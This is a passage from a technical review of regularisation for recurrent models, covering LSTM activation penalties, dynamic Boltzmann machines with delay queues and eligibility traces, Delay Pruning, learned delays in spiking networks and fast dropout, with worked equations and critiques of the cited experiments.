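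An LSTM is partly protected from TAR because it can change its memory cells or lower layers without penalty. In a gated recurrent unit, h_t is both output and memory, so TAR acts on the memory itself. With the coefficients chosen for the LSTM, AR and TAR lowered a gated recurrent unit's test perplexity by 2.2 points, compared with 5.9 for the LSTM. The smaller improvement fits this explanation, but Merity and colleagues did not look for better coefficients for the gated recurrent unit.

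The norm stabiliser is based on the assumption that information lies in the direction of the state. It lets a parity network flip between two states of equal length without penalty, but it would penalise a counter that stores a total as the size of its activations. Krueger and Memisevic's character-level results come closest to directly testing the two assumptions. In a rectified linear network, the score was 1.62 bits with no penalty, 1.48 with the norm stabiliser and 2.19 with a penalty on any change in the state, with both penalties using a coefficient of 500. A vector always changes by at least as much as its length does, so the same coefficient makes the second penalty stronger. Lowering the second penalty's coefficient to 50 still gave 1.84, worse than no penalty, but they did not try values as low as those used for TAR.

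Fraternal and adversarial dropout penalise differences between the predictions of two copies of the network, so they allow sudden changes that both copies make. Both methods are based on the assumption that no prediction should depend on a few units or connections, which favours storing each fact in several places. In the parity task, a copy that misses one flip gives the wrong answer until it misses another, so the penalty would strongly encourage this redundancy. That could hurt a small network that needs all its units to store different facts.

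### How much is due to tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) argued in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* that much of the reported progress in language modelling came from careful choice of settings. They tuned three architectures automatically, using about 1,500 trials for one of their LSTMs. Two newer designs had beaten the LSTM on the Penn Treebank in earlier publications. A recurrent highway network had reached a test perplexity of 65.4, and a design found by automated search had reached 64.0. After tuning at a similar size, they scored 62.2 and 59.7, but the LSTM beat both with 58.3. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. This difference was larger than the effect of any single regulariser in the AWD-LSTM's results on WikiText-2.

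Tuning and regularisation overlap as explanations, because five of the seven settings that the tuner adjusted for deep LSTMs were dropout rates or the strength of weight decay. Removing variational dropout from the recurrent state of the best LSTM raised its perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5. Changing the form of the recurrent regulariser had less consistent effects. Replacing variational dropout with Semeniuta's recurrent dropout (with fixed masks) raised that LSTM's perplexity by 4.6 points but lowered the highway network's by 1.2.

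A fair comparison of two regularisers therefore requires tuning both with equal effort. Adding a new regulariser to a baseline and tuning only that regulariser favours it, while removing a part from a finished model without retuning exaggerates that part's value. Melis and colleagues also estimated that random variation between training runs amounts to about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank, and they treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. By that standard, the 11.6 points for weight dropping far exceed random variation, but the differences between the AWD-LSTM, fraternal dropout and adversarial dropout on the Penn Treebank are too small to rank them.

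The later result that beat all three supports the objection. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, tuned a two-layer LSTM with 24 million weights as a baseline for a new architecture. It used weight averaging and ordinary dropout on the recurrent state, but no AR, TAR or penalty on disagreement, and it reached a test perplexity of 54.6. Long training was part of the reason. Its validation perplexity was 55.8 with up to 964 passes through the data, but 57.5 with 145 passes and shorter training segments. This 1.7-point difference is nearly twice adversarial dropout's improvement over the AWD-LSTM.

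## The dynamic Boltzmann machine: delays, memory traces and exact learning

Unlike the LSTMs in the previous sections, which keep their memory in cells and learn by backpropagation through time, the dynamic Boltzmann machine stores its past in queues and decaying sums and computes an exact gradient at every step. Osogami and Otsuka (2015) introduced it as a model of binary time series in *Seven neurons memorizing sequences of alphabetical images via spike-timing dependent plasticity*. Dasgupta and colleagues later attributed the poor results of dropout to this design, but the model's equations support only part of their explanation. A mask that treats each past value separately does conflict with the model's compact storage of the past. However, the model has inputs that dropout can act on, and the absence of sampling does not prevent dropout from being used.

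### Boltzmann machines and sampling

A Boltzmann machine assigns a probability to every pattern of zeros and ones that its units can form. Osogami (2017), in *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models*, defines it through an energy E:

```
E(x) = - Σ_i b_i x_i - Σ_(i<j) w_ij x_i x_j
P(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z
```

Here x_i is the value of unit i, b_i is its bias and w_ij is the weight between units i and j. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Patterns with lower energy are more likely. For example, if two units have no biases and a weight of 1 between them, the energy is −1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The four terms of Z are then 1, 1, 1 and 2.72, so both units are on with probability 2.72 / 5.72 = 0.48.

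Training compares the data with the model. With learning rate η, each weight changes by

```
w_ij ← w_ij + η (average of x_i x_j in the data - average of x_i x_j under the model)
```

If the two units are both on in 80% of the training patterns, the difference is 0.32 and the weight grows. The average over the data is easy to compute, but the average under the model requires a sum over every possible pattern, and a machine with 100 units has about 10^30 of them.

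Programs therefore estimate the second average from samples. Gibbs sampling redraws one unit at a time, using its probability given the current values of all the others, until the patterns follow the model's distribution. This can take many steps, and the program has to repeat them whenever the weights change.

Many Boltzmann machines also have hidden units, which correspond to nothing in the data but let the model represent dependencies that weights between pairs of visible units cannot. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one visible and one hidden layer, with no connections inside either, so a program can sample a whole layer at once. Contrastive divergence saves more time by starting the sampling from training data and stopping after a fixed number of steps, usually before the samples have settled (*Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, 2022). According to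 *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024), this shortcut made Boltzmann machines usable beyond toy problems, but it gives biased estimates.

### Dropout in restricted Boltzmann machines

Dropout fits easily into this procedure. Wang and Klabjan (2017), in *Regularization for Unsupervised Deep Neural Nets*, draw a mask m over the hidden units and sample with

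```
P(h_i = 1 | v) = m_i σ(c_i + Σ_j W_ij v_j)
P(v_j = 1 | h) = σ(b_j + Σ_i W_ij h_i)
```

where v and h are the visible and hidden values, b and c are their biases, and σ is the squashing function from the LSTM's gates. A hidden unit with m_i = 0 stays off, so for that training example the program samples from a smaller restricted Boltzmann machine. The visible units have no mask. DropConnect replaces W with M ⊙ W in both lines. Wang and Klabjan draw a new dropout mask for each example but a new DropConnect mask only for each batch, because the second kind is much larger.

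They tested both methods on restricted Boltzmann machines and on deeper networks built from them, and measured how well the learned features served for classification. The figures are mean test errors in per cent:

| Data and network | No regulariser | Dropout | DropConnect | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, deep belief network | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| MNIST digits, deep Boltzmann machine | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
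| NORB, images of objects | 11.00 | 11.15 | 11.19 | 10.93 |
| 20 Newsgroups, news documents | 30.8 | 28.8 | 35.2 | 30.1 |
| Reuters, newswire articles | 10.50 | 11.91 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| ISOLET, spoken letters | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 3.83 |

Dropout reduced the error in four of the six cases and DropConnect in three, whereas ordinary weight decay reduced it in all six. So did a version of DropConnect that always keeps the largest weights and drops only some of the others. This fits Wang and Klabjan's idea that dropping the most important weights changes the network too much.

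Tomczak (2013), in *Prediction of breast cancer recurrence using Classification Restricted Boltzmann Machine with Dropping*, obtained similarly mixed results on the records of 949 patients. His model had an extra output for whether the cancer would return within ten years of surgery, and each iteration of contrastive divergence used one random mask. With a learning rate of 0.01, dropout raised accuracy at all four network sizes, from 54.8% to 67.9% with 5 hidden units but only from 73.5% to 73.8% with 15. With a learning rate of 0.1, it didn't raise accuracy at any size. DropConnect did worse than no regulariser in seven of the eight comparisons, but it was at a disadvantage because Tomczak halved the weights to the output when predicting after dropout and made no correction after DropConnect.

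Both studies show that a program can combine dropout masks with sampling, but not that sampling makes dropout reliable. They apply dropout to hidden units, which the dynamic Boltzmann machine lacks.

### Delay lines and traces

Earlier Boltzmann machines for time series had hidden units. *Boltzmann machines for time-series* (Osogami, 2017) reviews several of them, including the recurrent temporal restricted Boltzmann machine, whose training requires both contrastive divergence and backpropagation through time.

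In the dynamic Boltzmann machine every unit represents a piece of the data, such as one pixel in a column of an image. Unfolded in time, the model is a Boltzmann machine with one layer for each time step. The units of the present layer have connections to the past but none to each other. Given the past, they are therefore independent, and each has the probability

```
P(x_j^t = 1 | past) = σ( b_j + Σ_i Σ_(δ≥1) W_ij^δ x_i^(t-δ) )
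```

where the superscripts on x are time steps and δ is the number of steps back. This removes the need for sampling, because the model's average for a unit is just this probability. Instead of one sum over 2^N patterns, the program needs N separate calculations, each with two possible outcomes.

The remaining difficulty is the number of weights. With a separate weight for every pair of units at every distance in time, a model of the last T steps needs N²T of them, and a model of an unlimited past needs infinitely many. *Learning dynamic Boltzmann machines with spike-timing dependent plasticity* solves this by making the weights share a few learned numbers. Each connection from unit i to unit j has a fixed delay d. In the simplest version,

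```
W_ij^δ = u_ij λ^(δ-d) - v_ji μ^δ       for δ ≥ d
W_ij^δ = - v_ij μ^(-δ) - v_ji μ^δ      for δ < d
```

Training adjusts only u, v and the biases, while the decay rates λ and μ, both between 0 and 1, stay fixed. The shape of these curves comes from spike-timing dependent plasticity, the observation that a connection between two neurons grows stronger if the sender fires shortly before the receiver and weaker if it fires shortly after. A positive u_ij makes unit j more likely to fire just after a signal from unit i arrives, while a positive v_ij makes unit j less likely to fire just before the signal arrives.

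Because the weights decay geometrically, the infinite sum over the past reduces to three numbers:

```
α_ij = Σ_(s ≤ t-d) λ^(t-s-d) x_i^s       signals that have arrived at j
β_ij = Σ_(t-d < s < t) μ^(-(t-s)) x_i^s  signals still on their way to j
γ_i  = Σ_(s < t) μ^(t-s) x_i^s           everything unit i has sent

z_j = b_j + Σ_i (u_ij α_ij - v_ij β_ij - v_ji γ_i)
P(x_j^t = 1 | past) = σ(z_j)
```

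The first number, α, is the synaptic eligibility trace, which belongs to a connection. The third, γ, is the neural eligibility trace, which belongs to a unit. The second, β, comes from a delay line of length d − 1, a first-in first-out queue that holds the sender's most recent values. Signals closer to arrival count for more in β. When a value leaves the queue, the program multiplies α by λ and adds the value. One multiplication and one addition thus take the place of a sum over the whole past. (The papers' own update formula also multiplies the new value by λ, which scales the trace by a constant that u_ij can absorb.)

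Osogami and Otsuka used delays of 1 to 9 steps, and three traces of each kind with decay rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In their first test, a model with seven units had to reproduce an image of the word "SCIENCE", 7 pixels high and 35 wide, column by column. It succeeded after 130,000 passes, which took 85 seconds. The model has 301 learned parameters, more than the image's 245 pixels, but overfitting did no harm because the task was to memorise the image. Overfitting becomes a problem when the model has to predict sequences it has not seen.

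The traces carry useful information about the distant past. *Learning binary or real-valued time-series via spike-timing dependent plasticity* (Osogami, 2016) adapted the model to real-valued data and tested it on a noisy sine wave with a period of 100 steps. Its prediction error was up to 20% lower than that of a standard linear model that used only recent values.

### One exact update

After each prediction, the program compares the probability p_j = σ(z_j) with the actual value x_j and changes the learned numbers as follows:

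```
b_j  ← b_j  + η (x_j - p_j)
u_ij ← u_ij + η α_ij (x_j - p_j)
v_ij ← v_ij - η β_ij (x_j - p_j) - η γ_j (x_i - p_i)
```

The last line has two corrections because v_ij appears in two predictions, one for unit j and one for unit i.

In an example with two units, A and B, signals from A take 3 steps to reach B, and signals from B reach A at the next step without a queue. Both decay rates are 0.5, and the units have no connections to themselves. A fired 2 and 4 steps ago, and B fired 1 step ago. A's older signal arrived at B one step ago and has faded by half, so α_AB = 0.5. The newer signal is still in the queue, so β_AB = 0.5^(−2) = 4. The neural traces are γ_A = 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125 and γ_B = 0.5.

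Suppose that b_B = 0, u_AB = 2, v_AB = 0.1 and v_BA = 0.32. Then

```
z_B = 0 + 2 × 0.5 - 0.1 × 4 - 0.32 × 0.3125 = 0.5
p_B = σ(0.5) = 0.622
```

B then fires, so its error is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. A had a probability of 0.4 and stays silent, so its error is −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are:

| Learned number | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_B | 0 | 0.1 × 0.378 | 0.038 |
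| u_AB | 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.378 | 2.019 |
| v_AB | 0.1 | −0.1 × 4 × 0.378 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | −0.031 |
| v_BA | 0.32 | −0.1 × 0.3125 × 0.378 | 0.308 |

The largest change is in v_AB, because its positive value had made B less likely to fire while a signal from A was about to arrive, and B fired then. With the same history, the updated model would give B a 0.75 probability of firing.

This update needs no random numbers or backpropagation through time, because the queues and traces depend only on the data, the delays and the decay rates. For example, α_AB would still be 0.5 if u_AB were different.

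### Dropout without hidden units

Dasgupta and colleagues give three reasons why dropout and DropConnect suit this model badly: it has no hidden units, it uses queues, and its learning rule does not use sampling. Their evidence is one experiment on predicting video frames, in which both methods did worse than Delay Pruning, their own method of shortening randomly chosen delays. The experiment compares the methods' performance but does not test any of the reasons separately, so each reason remains an assertion that the equations can support or weaken but not confirm.

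The dynamic Boltzmann machine has no hidden units, so it cannot use the dropout approach of restricted Boltzmann machines. Every unit is a target at one step and an input at later steps. If a mask set the target to zero, the model would learn to predict zeros that are not in the data. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by unfolding the model in time and masking only past layers.

Osogami showed in a 2016 paper that the dynamic Boltzmann machine is a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Its inputs are the contents of the queues and the traces, and dropout can mask them. According to earlier work that Wang and Klabjan describe, dropout on the inputs of such models acts approximately as weight decay that adapts to the data. DropConnect needs only weights, so the lack of hidden units does not rule it out.

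Dropout may still help less here than in a deep network. The traces cannot co-adapt as hidden units can, because training does not change how the model computes them. But the weights on two similar inputs can come to depend on each other, and dropout would discourage that.

### Masks on a stored past

The queues and traces cause a more serious difficulty, because masking a unit's latest value leaves all the earlier values stored in them unchanged. In a feedforward network, dropping a unit removes it from the whole calculation for one example. In the seven-unit dynamic Boltzmann machine, each unit's past values are held in 7 outgoing queues (one of them to itself), 21 synaptic traces at the far ends of those queues, and 3 neural traces.

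A signal also affects predictions before it arrives, often in the opposite direction. In the example above, B's probability before the update was 0.62. Masking A's newer signal, which is still in the queue, would have raised it to 0.73. Masking the older signal, which has already arrived, would have lowered it to 0.38. Dropping one value can therefore raise the receiver's probability at first and lower it a few steps later.

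A dropped signal is missing from the memory trace for as long as it would have contributed to it. With a decay rate of 0.75, that contribution would still be 5.6% of its original strength ten steps after the signal arrived. Dasgupta and colleagues do not mention this effect, which follows from the equations for the traces.

How much harm this does depends on where and when the program applies the mask. There are at least four possibilities:

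| What the mask covers | Effect on the stored past | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each past value separately, with new masks at every prediction | None | The program has to keep the whole past |
| Each value once, as it enters the queues | Dropped values are missing for good | No extra storage |
| Each queue entry and trace, only while the program reads it | None | One zero hides everything in a trace |
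| The traces themselves, overwritten at every step | The past disappears, as in a masked LSTM cell | The model loses its long memory |

The first option is the most literal form of dropout in the unfolded model, but it conflicts with the model's design. A trace is a single number, so a program cannot remove an old value from it without knowing that value. After 1,000 steps, each prediction would need up to 1,000 mask entries per unit and a new sum over the whole past. The model would lose the main benefit of its shared weights, which is a constant amount of computation per step.

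The second option keeps that benefit and does much less damage than fresh masks on an LSTM cell. Each value is masked only once, so its chance of being kept does not fall with age, as it does in a masked cell. The noise is also fairly mild. If a unit fires at every step and the decay rate is 0.75, the trace settles at 4. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and the usual rescaling, masks on entry make the trace vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under the third option, the trace would be read as either 0 or 8, a standard deviation of 4. However, noise that enters with the data carries over between steps, with a correlation of 0.75 in this example, while a mask used only for reading can be independent at every step.

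Dasgupta and colleagues do not specify how often they drew their masks or whether dropped values stayed out of the traces, so their results apply to one unspecified version of dropout. Comparing the second and third options would test whether persistence matters. Repeating the comparison with every delay set to 1, which leaves no queues, would show how much the queues contribute.

### Learning without sampling is not an obstacle

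The third reason is the weakest, because dropout does not need sampling to work and does not always work well with it. LSTMs and feedforward networks also learn from gradients that need no samples from the model, and dropout works in both. Restricted Boltzmann machines do need samples, and dropout gave mixed results in them.

A mask is easy to add to the learning rule. The program replaces α, β and γ with their masked values in both the prediction and the update. If the mask hides α_AB in the example, z_B falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and p_B falls to 0.378. B's error grows to 0.622, but u_AB does not change because its input was zero. The update follows the exact gradient for the masked model. Random draws decide which inputs are present, but the program still does not have to generate patterns from the model.

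Some of the exactness does disappear. Osogami and Otsuka stress that their rule raises the likelihood of the data without approximation. With dropout, each update follows the gradient for one random mask, and only the average over many masks has a fixed objective. But the same is true of every network trained with dropout, and it does not explain why the dynamic Boltzmann machine should do worse than the others. (Fast dropout avoids most of the random draws by approximating their combined effect with a normal distribution.)

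The model can avoid sampling only because it has no hidden units, so this reason depends on the first. A later version of the dynamic Boltzmann machine, described in Osogami's review of time-series models, adds hidden units, and dropout could be applied to them as in a restricted Boltzmann machine. However, this version has to sample the hidden values at every step. Without further approximation, the computation needed to update the weights leading into the hidden units also grows with the length of the series, because a hidden value can be evaluated only by how well it helps to predict what comes later.

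## Delay Pruning: shortening randomly chosen delays during training

Delay Pruning regularises the dynamic Boltzmann machine by changing when signals arrive instead of removing them. It sets randomly chosen delays to a single step during training, then uses the network that did best on validation data for the final test. Dasgupta and colleagues found that this gave better predictions than dropout or DropConnect. But their experiments do not separate the effect of the random changes from the effect of finding better delays, and later dynamic Boltzmann machines seem to have stopped using the method. In spiking networks, which can also have delays, randomly replacing connections has worked about as well as training the delays.

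### The algorithm

Dasgupta and colleagues designed the method for any network with first-in first-out queues. In the dynamic Boltzmann machine it works as follows:

1. The program gives every connection a random whole-number delay d from 1 to 7. The connection's queue holds d − 1 values, so a delay of 1 means no queue.
2. In each training cycle, the program makes a random draw for each queue. With probability p the connection keeps its original delay, and otherwise its delay becomes 1.
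3. The program trains the resulting network with the usual exact learning rule.
4. Every 500 epochs, it tests the network on a validation sequence. If the network has the lowest loss so far, the program stores its weights and delays.
5. When training ends, the program uses the stored network, unchanged, for the final test.

Dasgupta and colleagues call p the probability of pruning, but in their listed steps it is the probability of keeping a delay, or q in the notation used here. The two readings agree at 0.5, the value in both main experiments, but are opposites everywhere else. (The listed steps also mention only one random draw. The surrounding text describes the selection of individual queues.)

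The loss in step 4 is the negative log-likelihood of the sequence. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract the negative log-likelihood under the true process. That value is the same for every network on a fixed validation sequence, so subtracting it does not change which network has the lowest loss. For real data, where the true process is unknown, they allow other measures, such as cross-entropy.

Delay Pruning keeps one thinned network and discards the rest, whereas dropout uses the whole network at test time. The method is closer to a random search than to bagging, to which Dasgupta and colleagues compare it, because bagging averages the predictions of many models. The stored weights were also trained under many different sets of delays, so they may not be the best ones for the delays stored with them.

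### What a shorter delay does to a signal

Suppose unit i fires once, at step 0, and its connection to unit j has a delay of 4. With decay rates of 0.5, the definitions of the synaptic trace α and the queue term β give the following values:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace α, delay 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trace α, delay 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
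| Queue term β, delay 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue term β, delay 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the delay moves the signal three steps earlier but does not remove it. From step 4 onwards, the trace is an eighth of what it would have been with the original delay, which fits Dasgupta and colleagues' description of the method as shortening the memory of past spikes.

The shorter delay also eliminates the queue term, which can reverse the signal's effect. For example, if the weight on the trace, u_ij, is 1 and the weight on the queue term, v_ij, is 0.1, the spike at the original delay changes unit j's input by −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8 in the first three steps, making j less likely to fire. At a delay of 1, it changes the input by +1, +0.5 and +0.25. These figures exclude the sender's own trace, γ_i, which is the same in both cases. Dropping the spike would make all these changes zero, so in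 this example Delay Pruning disturbs the early predictions more than dropout would.

A connection without a queue is also simpler. Unit j already receives γ_i, which in this example is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, exactly half of α at a delay of 1, so the two traces carry the same information whenever their decay rates match. With Osogami and Otsuka's settings, reducing a delay from 7 to 1 leaves three distinct inputs from one unit to another instead of nine. This could reduce overfitting even if the program chose the short delays once and never changed them.

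Changing a delay in the middle of a sequence raises a practical problem, because the existing trace belongs to the old delay. A program can convert it exactly with

```
α (delay 1) = λ^(d-1) α (delay d) + Σ_(t-d < s < t) λ^(t-s-1) x_i^s
```

where the sum covers the values still in the queue. If the program simply empties the queue instead, the spikes waiting there never reach the trace, and the method partly becomes dropout. Dasgupta and colleagues don't describe this step. They reset all traces after each batch of training samples, so changing the delays only at those points would avoid the problem, but they also write that pruning ran continuously.

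### A Markov chain that favours short delays

The first experiment used seven binary series. At each step, a series kept its value with probability 0.95 and switched with probability 0.05. The network had one unit for each series, and each unit connected to every unit, including itself. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on 100,000 data items and tested it on 10,000. They then compared the model's negative log-likelihood on the test data with that of the true process. The correlation between the two was 0.6769 without Delay Pruning and 0.9275 with it.

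The squared correlation between the two sets of values was 0.46 without Delay Pruning and 0.86 with it. However, correlation measures a model's quality only indirectly, and it would stay the same if every estimate doubled. Under the true process, a switch adds 3.0 to the negative log-likelihood and an unchanged value adds only 0.05, so a model can achieve a high correlation mainly by giving worse scores to sequences with more switches. The average difference between the two losses, which the algorithm already uses to pick the best network, would have been more informative.

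Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the weak result without Delay Pruning. The training set held more than 300 items for each of the network's 301 learned numbers, although Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as deliberately small.

The delays are a better explanation. In this process, only the latest value of a series helps to predict the next one. A unit whose connection to itself has a delay of 1 gives that value the most weight, because the trace weights the last three values 1 : 0.5 : 0.25, latest first. With a delay of 4 and a single decay rate of 0.5, the queue term weights them 2 : 4 : 8, so the latest value counts least. With three decay rates, the model can cancel some of this effect, but it has to learn to do so.

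With random delays from 1 to 7, on average only one of the seven self-connections starts with a delay of 1. Pruning half the queues raises the average to four. If six self-connections start with longer delays, one draw in 64 shortens all six, so a program that tests many draws has a good chance of finding a network that suits the process almost perfectly. The experiment shows that Delay Pruning can find short delays when they are the right choice, but it gives little information about data in which the useful signals are several steps old.

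### Moving digits

The second experiment was harder. Each video in the moving MNIST collection shows two handwritten digits that drift around a square and bounce off its edges. Dasgupta and colleagues reduced the frames from 64 by 64 pixels to 16 by 16 and made every pixel black or white. They trained on 100 videos and tested on 50. The network had to reproduce the opening frames of each video and predict the next five. (They give the number of opening frames as both 14 and 15, but the videos have 19 frames, so only 14 leaves five to predict.)

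With one unit for each of the 256 pixels in a frame, the network has 65,536 queues. With three traces of each kind, it has 393,472 learned parameters, slightly more than the number of pixels in the training frames, so overfitting is a danger. The best accuracy with Delay Pruning was 97.47%, against 92.35% for the unregularised network, which is equivalent to 6.5 wrong pixels per frame instead of 19.6. Errors began to build up after the third predicted frame.

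Most of each frame is black, so high accuracy is easy to achieve. Always predicting a black frame would beat the unregularised network if the digits covered fewer than 20 pixels on average. This is plausible, because MNIST digits are at most 20 pixels high and shrink to about 5 at this resolution. If each digit covered 8 pixels, a black frame would score 93.75%. It would match the 97.47% achieved with Delay Pruning only if the two digits together covered fewer than 7 pixels, which is unlikely, so the network with Delay Pruning had probably learned something about the digits. Dasgupta and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the accuracy of repeating the last known frame.

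The paper describes 97.47% as the best case and gives no average or spread across training runs. The only other check was to scramble the learned weights, which destroyed the network's ability to reproduce or predict the videos.

For the comparison, Dasgupta and colleagues applied dropout and DropConnect to every past layer of the unfolded machine. Accuracy depended on p for all three methods, and Delay Pruning did better than both alternatives. They call the difference significant, but they present these results as curves, without numerical scores or a statistical test. They also don't mention whether they used the same selection on validation data for the dropout and DropConnect networks. If they did not, the selection may explain part of Delay Pruning's advantage. The ambiguity about p matters here too, because the comparison covers values other than 0.5.

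### Random noise or a search for better delays

During training, Delay Pruning adds noise, reduces the average delay (from 4 steps to 2.5 at p = 0.5) and chooses the best network found. Any of these changes could improve predictions. Two experiments that Dasgupta and colleagues do not discuss would help to separate their effects. A network with every delay fixed at 1 would have the short delays without the noise. Choosing the best of many networks, each with its own fixed random delays, would test the effect of selection.

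The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the whole procedure improved this model on two tasks, one of which rewards short delays. It does not establish that random truncation is a better source of noise than a random mask.

### Later dynamic Boltzmann machines

In *Nonlinear Dynamic Boltzmann Machines for Time-series Prediction*, Dasgupta and Osogami (2016), two of Delay Pruning's three inventors, soon presented a version of the model that does not use the method. They adapted the model to real-valued data and added a recurrent layer with fixed random weights. They gave all connections the same delay, tested several values for that delay, and cited the Delay Pruning paper only as evidence that the binary model can handle large inputs.

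The choice of delay made little difference to the new model. On weekly US fuel prices, the test error was 0.0580, 0.0564 and 0.0605 for delays of 2, 3 and 4 steps. On monthly sunspot numbers, it was 0.0825, 0.0770 and 0.0774. The worst delay was about 7% worse than the best on each task. However, Dasgupta and Osogami picked the best decay rate for each delay using the test data, which may hide larger differences. An LSTM had test errors of 0.0674 on fuel prices and 0.0734 on sunspot numbers, but took 16 times as long to train on the sunspot data.

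The new model also has less need for pruning. It gives each value in a queue its own weight, so the latest value no longer has to count less than older ones. Test error on fuel prices rose at larger decay rates, which Dasgupta and Osogami took as a sign of possible overfitting. They recommended choosing the settings carefully and did not add a regulariser.

Using the same delay for every connection became the usual choice. Osogami assumes this throughout his 2017 review of the family, including when he describes the version with hidden units from Osogami, Kajino and Sekiyama (2017), *Bidirectional Learning for Time-series Models with Hidden Units*, and the version for patterns in continuous space from Kajino (2017), *A Functional Dynamic Boltzmann Machine*. The review mentions Delay Pruning once, as a way to tune delays, which fits the interpretation of the method as a search. A shared delay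 is also convenient because all the connections from a unit can use the same traces and a program can compute the predictions with a few matrix products, whereas Delay Pruning needs separate delays for different connections.

For the other settings, the group used gradients. *Learning the values of the hyperparameters of a dynamic Boltzmann machine* (Osogami and Dasgupta, 2017) adjusted the decay rate during training, using an approximation that keeps the time per step constant however long the series is. A later paper, *Second Order Techniques for Learning Time-series with Structural Breaks* (Osogami, 2021), proposed a more conventional regulariser for time-series models, a penalty that does not depend on the scale of the data, but it shares one idea with Delay Pruning. Its method trains several models with different settings and, at each step, uses the one that has recently performed best.

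### Spiking networks with learned delays

Researchers have studied the benefits of well-chosen delays in spiking neural networks. Each unit adds up its inputs over time, loses part of the total at each step, and sends out a spike when the total crosses a threshold. As in the dynamic Boltzmann machine, a spike can take several steps to arrive. According to *Extending Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity to Learning Synaptic Delays* (2025), earlier research inferred that delays and connection strengths contribute about equally to what a network can represent. If so, shortening half the delays at random could disturb a network as much as dropping many of its weights. *Congestion-Aware Dynamic Axonal Delay for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) is a more recent study of delays.

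Queant, Rançon and colleagues (2025), in *DelRec*, learn the delays on recurrent connections by gradient descent. A delay is normally a whole number of steps, which has no gradient, so they allow fractions during training and split each spike between neighbouring steps. They also spread its arrival more widely at first. A spike with delay d arrives k steps later with strength

```
h(k) = max(0, (1 + r - |k - (1 + d)|) / (1 + r)²)
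```

where r sets the width of the spread. With d = 2 and r = 1, a quarter of the spike arrives after two steps, half after three and a quarter after four. Training gradually reduces r to nearly zero, and the program then rounds each delay to a whole number. Delay Pruning makes abrupt jumps between two possible delays, whereas this method moves each delay smoothly towards a better value.

Queant and colleagues also ran the kind of control experiment that the Delay Pruning paper lacks. They compared learned delays with fixed random ones in all their experiments and noted that other researchers often omit this comparison. When the task was to forecast a chaotic series whose changes depend on its own value some time earlier, the full method did better than fixed random delays in every setting. But when forecasting 20 steps ahead, learned delays without the narrowing spread did no better than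 fixed random ones. A network can therefore get much of the benefit of delays without learning them, and whether learning them adds anything depends on the training method.

In *Learning Delays Through Gradients and Structure*, Mészáros, Knight and Nowotny (2024) tested whether a network that can choose its connections needs to learn its delays at all. They trained networks with 256 hidden units and delays of up to 25 steps to recognise spoken digits. In some networks, the program removed connections during training when their weights fell to zero and used the gradient to choose replacements likely to be useful. The researchers compared networks that learned their connections, their delays, both or neither, starting with half of all possible connections and repeatedly halving the number.

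Learning the delays improved accuracy when the connections were fixed, but brought little further benefit when the network also learned its connections. The advantage of learning the connections grew as the network became sparser. Mészáros and colleagues point out that replacing a connection is itself a way to learn delays, because the new connection comes with a new random delay, which may be better than an unhelpful old one. Choosing the new connections at random worked almost as well as using the gradient, so in their experiments sampling random delays was about as effective as adjusting them by gradient descent.

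Another possible explanation is that the program may have removed new connections before they had time to learn good delays. Removing connections less often brought no significant improvement, which counts against this. The results are averages of three runs on one dataset. The networks that learned their connections also had to give all of a unit's outgoing weights the same sign, while the networks with fixed connections did not. This probably made the advantage of learning the connections look smaller than it was.

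These findings make it more plausible that Delay Pruning works as a search, but the comparison has limits. The dynamic Boltzmann machine in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments is fully connected, so a connection cannot be replaced with one elsewhere and can only have its original delay or a delay of 1. Mészáros and colleagues note that a search by replacement in a fully connected network would need several connections between each pair of units, and they see more reason to learn delays directly in such networks.

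Mészáros and colleagues also show that delays and dropout can be used together. They used a dropout rate of 0.4, batch normalisation, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushed unneeded connections towards removal. They do not report results without dropout, so its contribution is unknown. The wide initial spread in Queant and colleagues' method may also have a regularising effect, since it stops the network from relying on exact arrival times early in training, but Queant and colleagues present it as a way to explore long delays.

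## Replacing random noise with a calculated penalty: fast dropout and reservoir computing

Dropout, zoneout and Delay Pruning all disturb a network at random during training. Sometimes a program can calculate the average effect of such disturbances and add it to the training error as a penalty, without drawing random numbers. Fast dropout does this for trained recurrent networks, and Linearized Multi-Noise Training does it for reservoir computers, whose recurrent weights never change. In experiments, both did better than simple penalties on weight size. But a calculated penalty can still shorten a network's memory if it acts on the weights that hold that memory.

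### How weight decay shortens a memory

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, shows the danger most clearly. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a memory with one linear unit and no input as a simple example:

```
x_t = w x_(t-1),   so   x_t = w^t x_0
```

After 50 steps, about 7.7% of the starting value remains with w = 0.95, but only 0.5% with w = 0.90. A weak penalty is enough to make this difference. If the prediction error near its minimum is (w − 0.95)², adding a penalty of 0.056w² moves the minimum to 0.90. In a feedforward layer, the same change would weaken the signal by only about 5%, because the weight is applied once.

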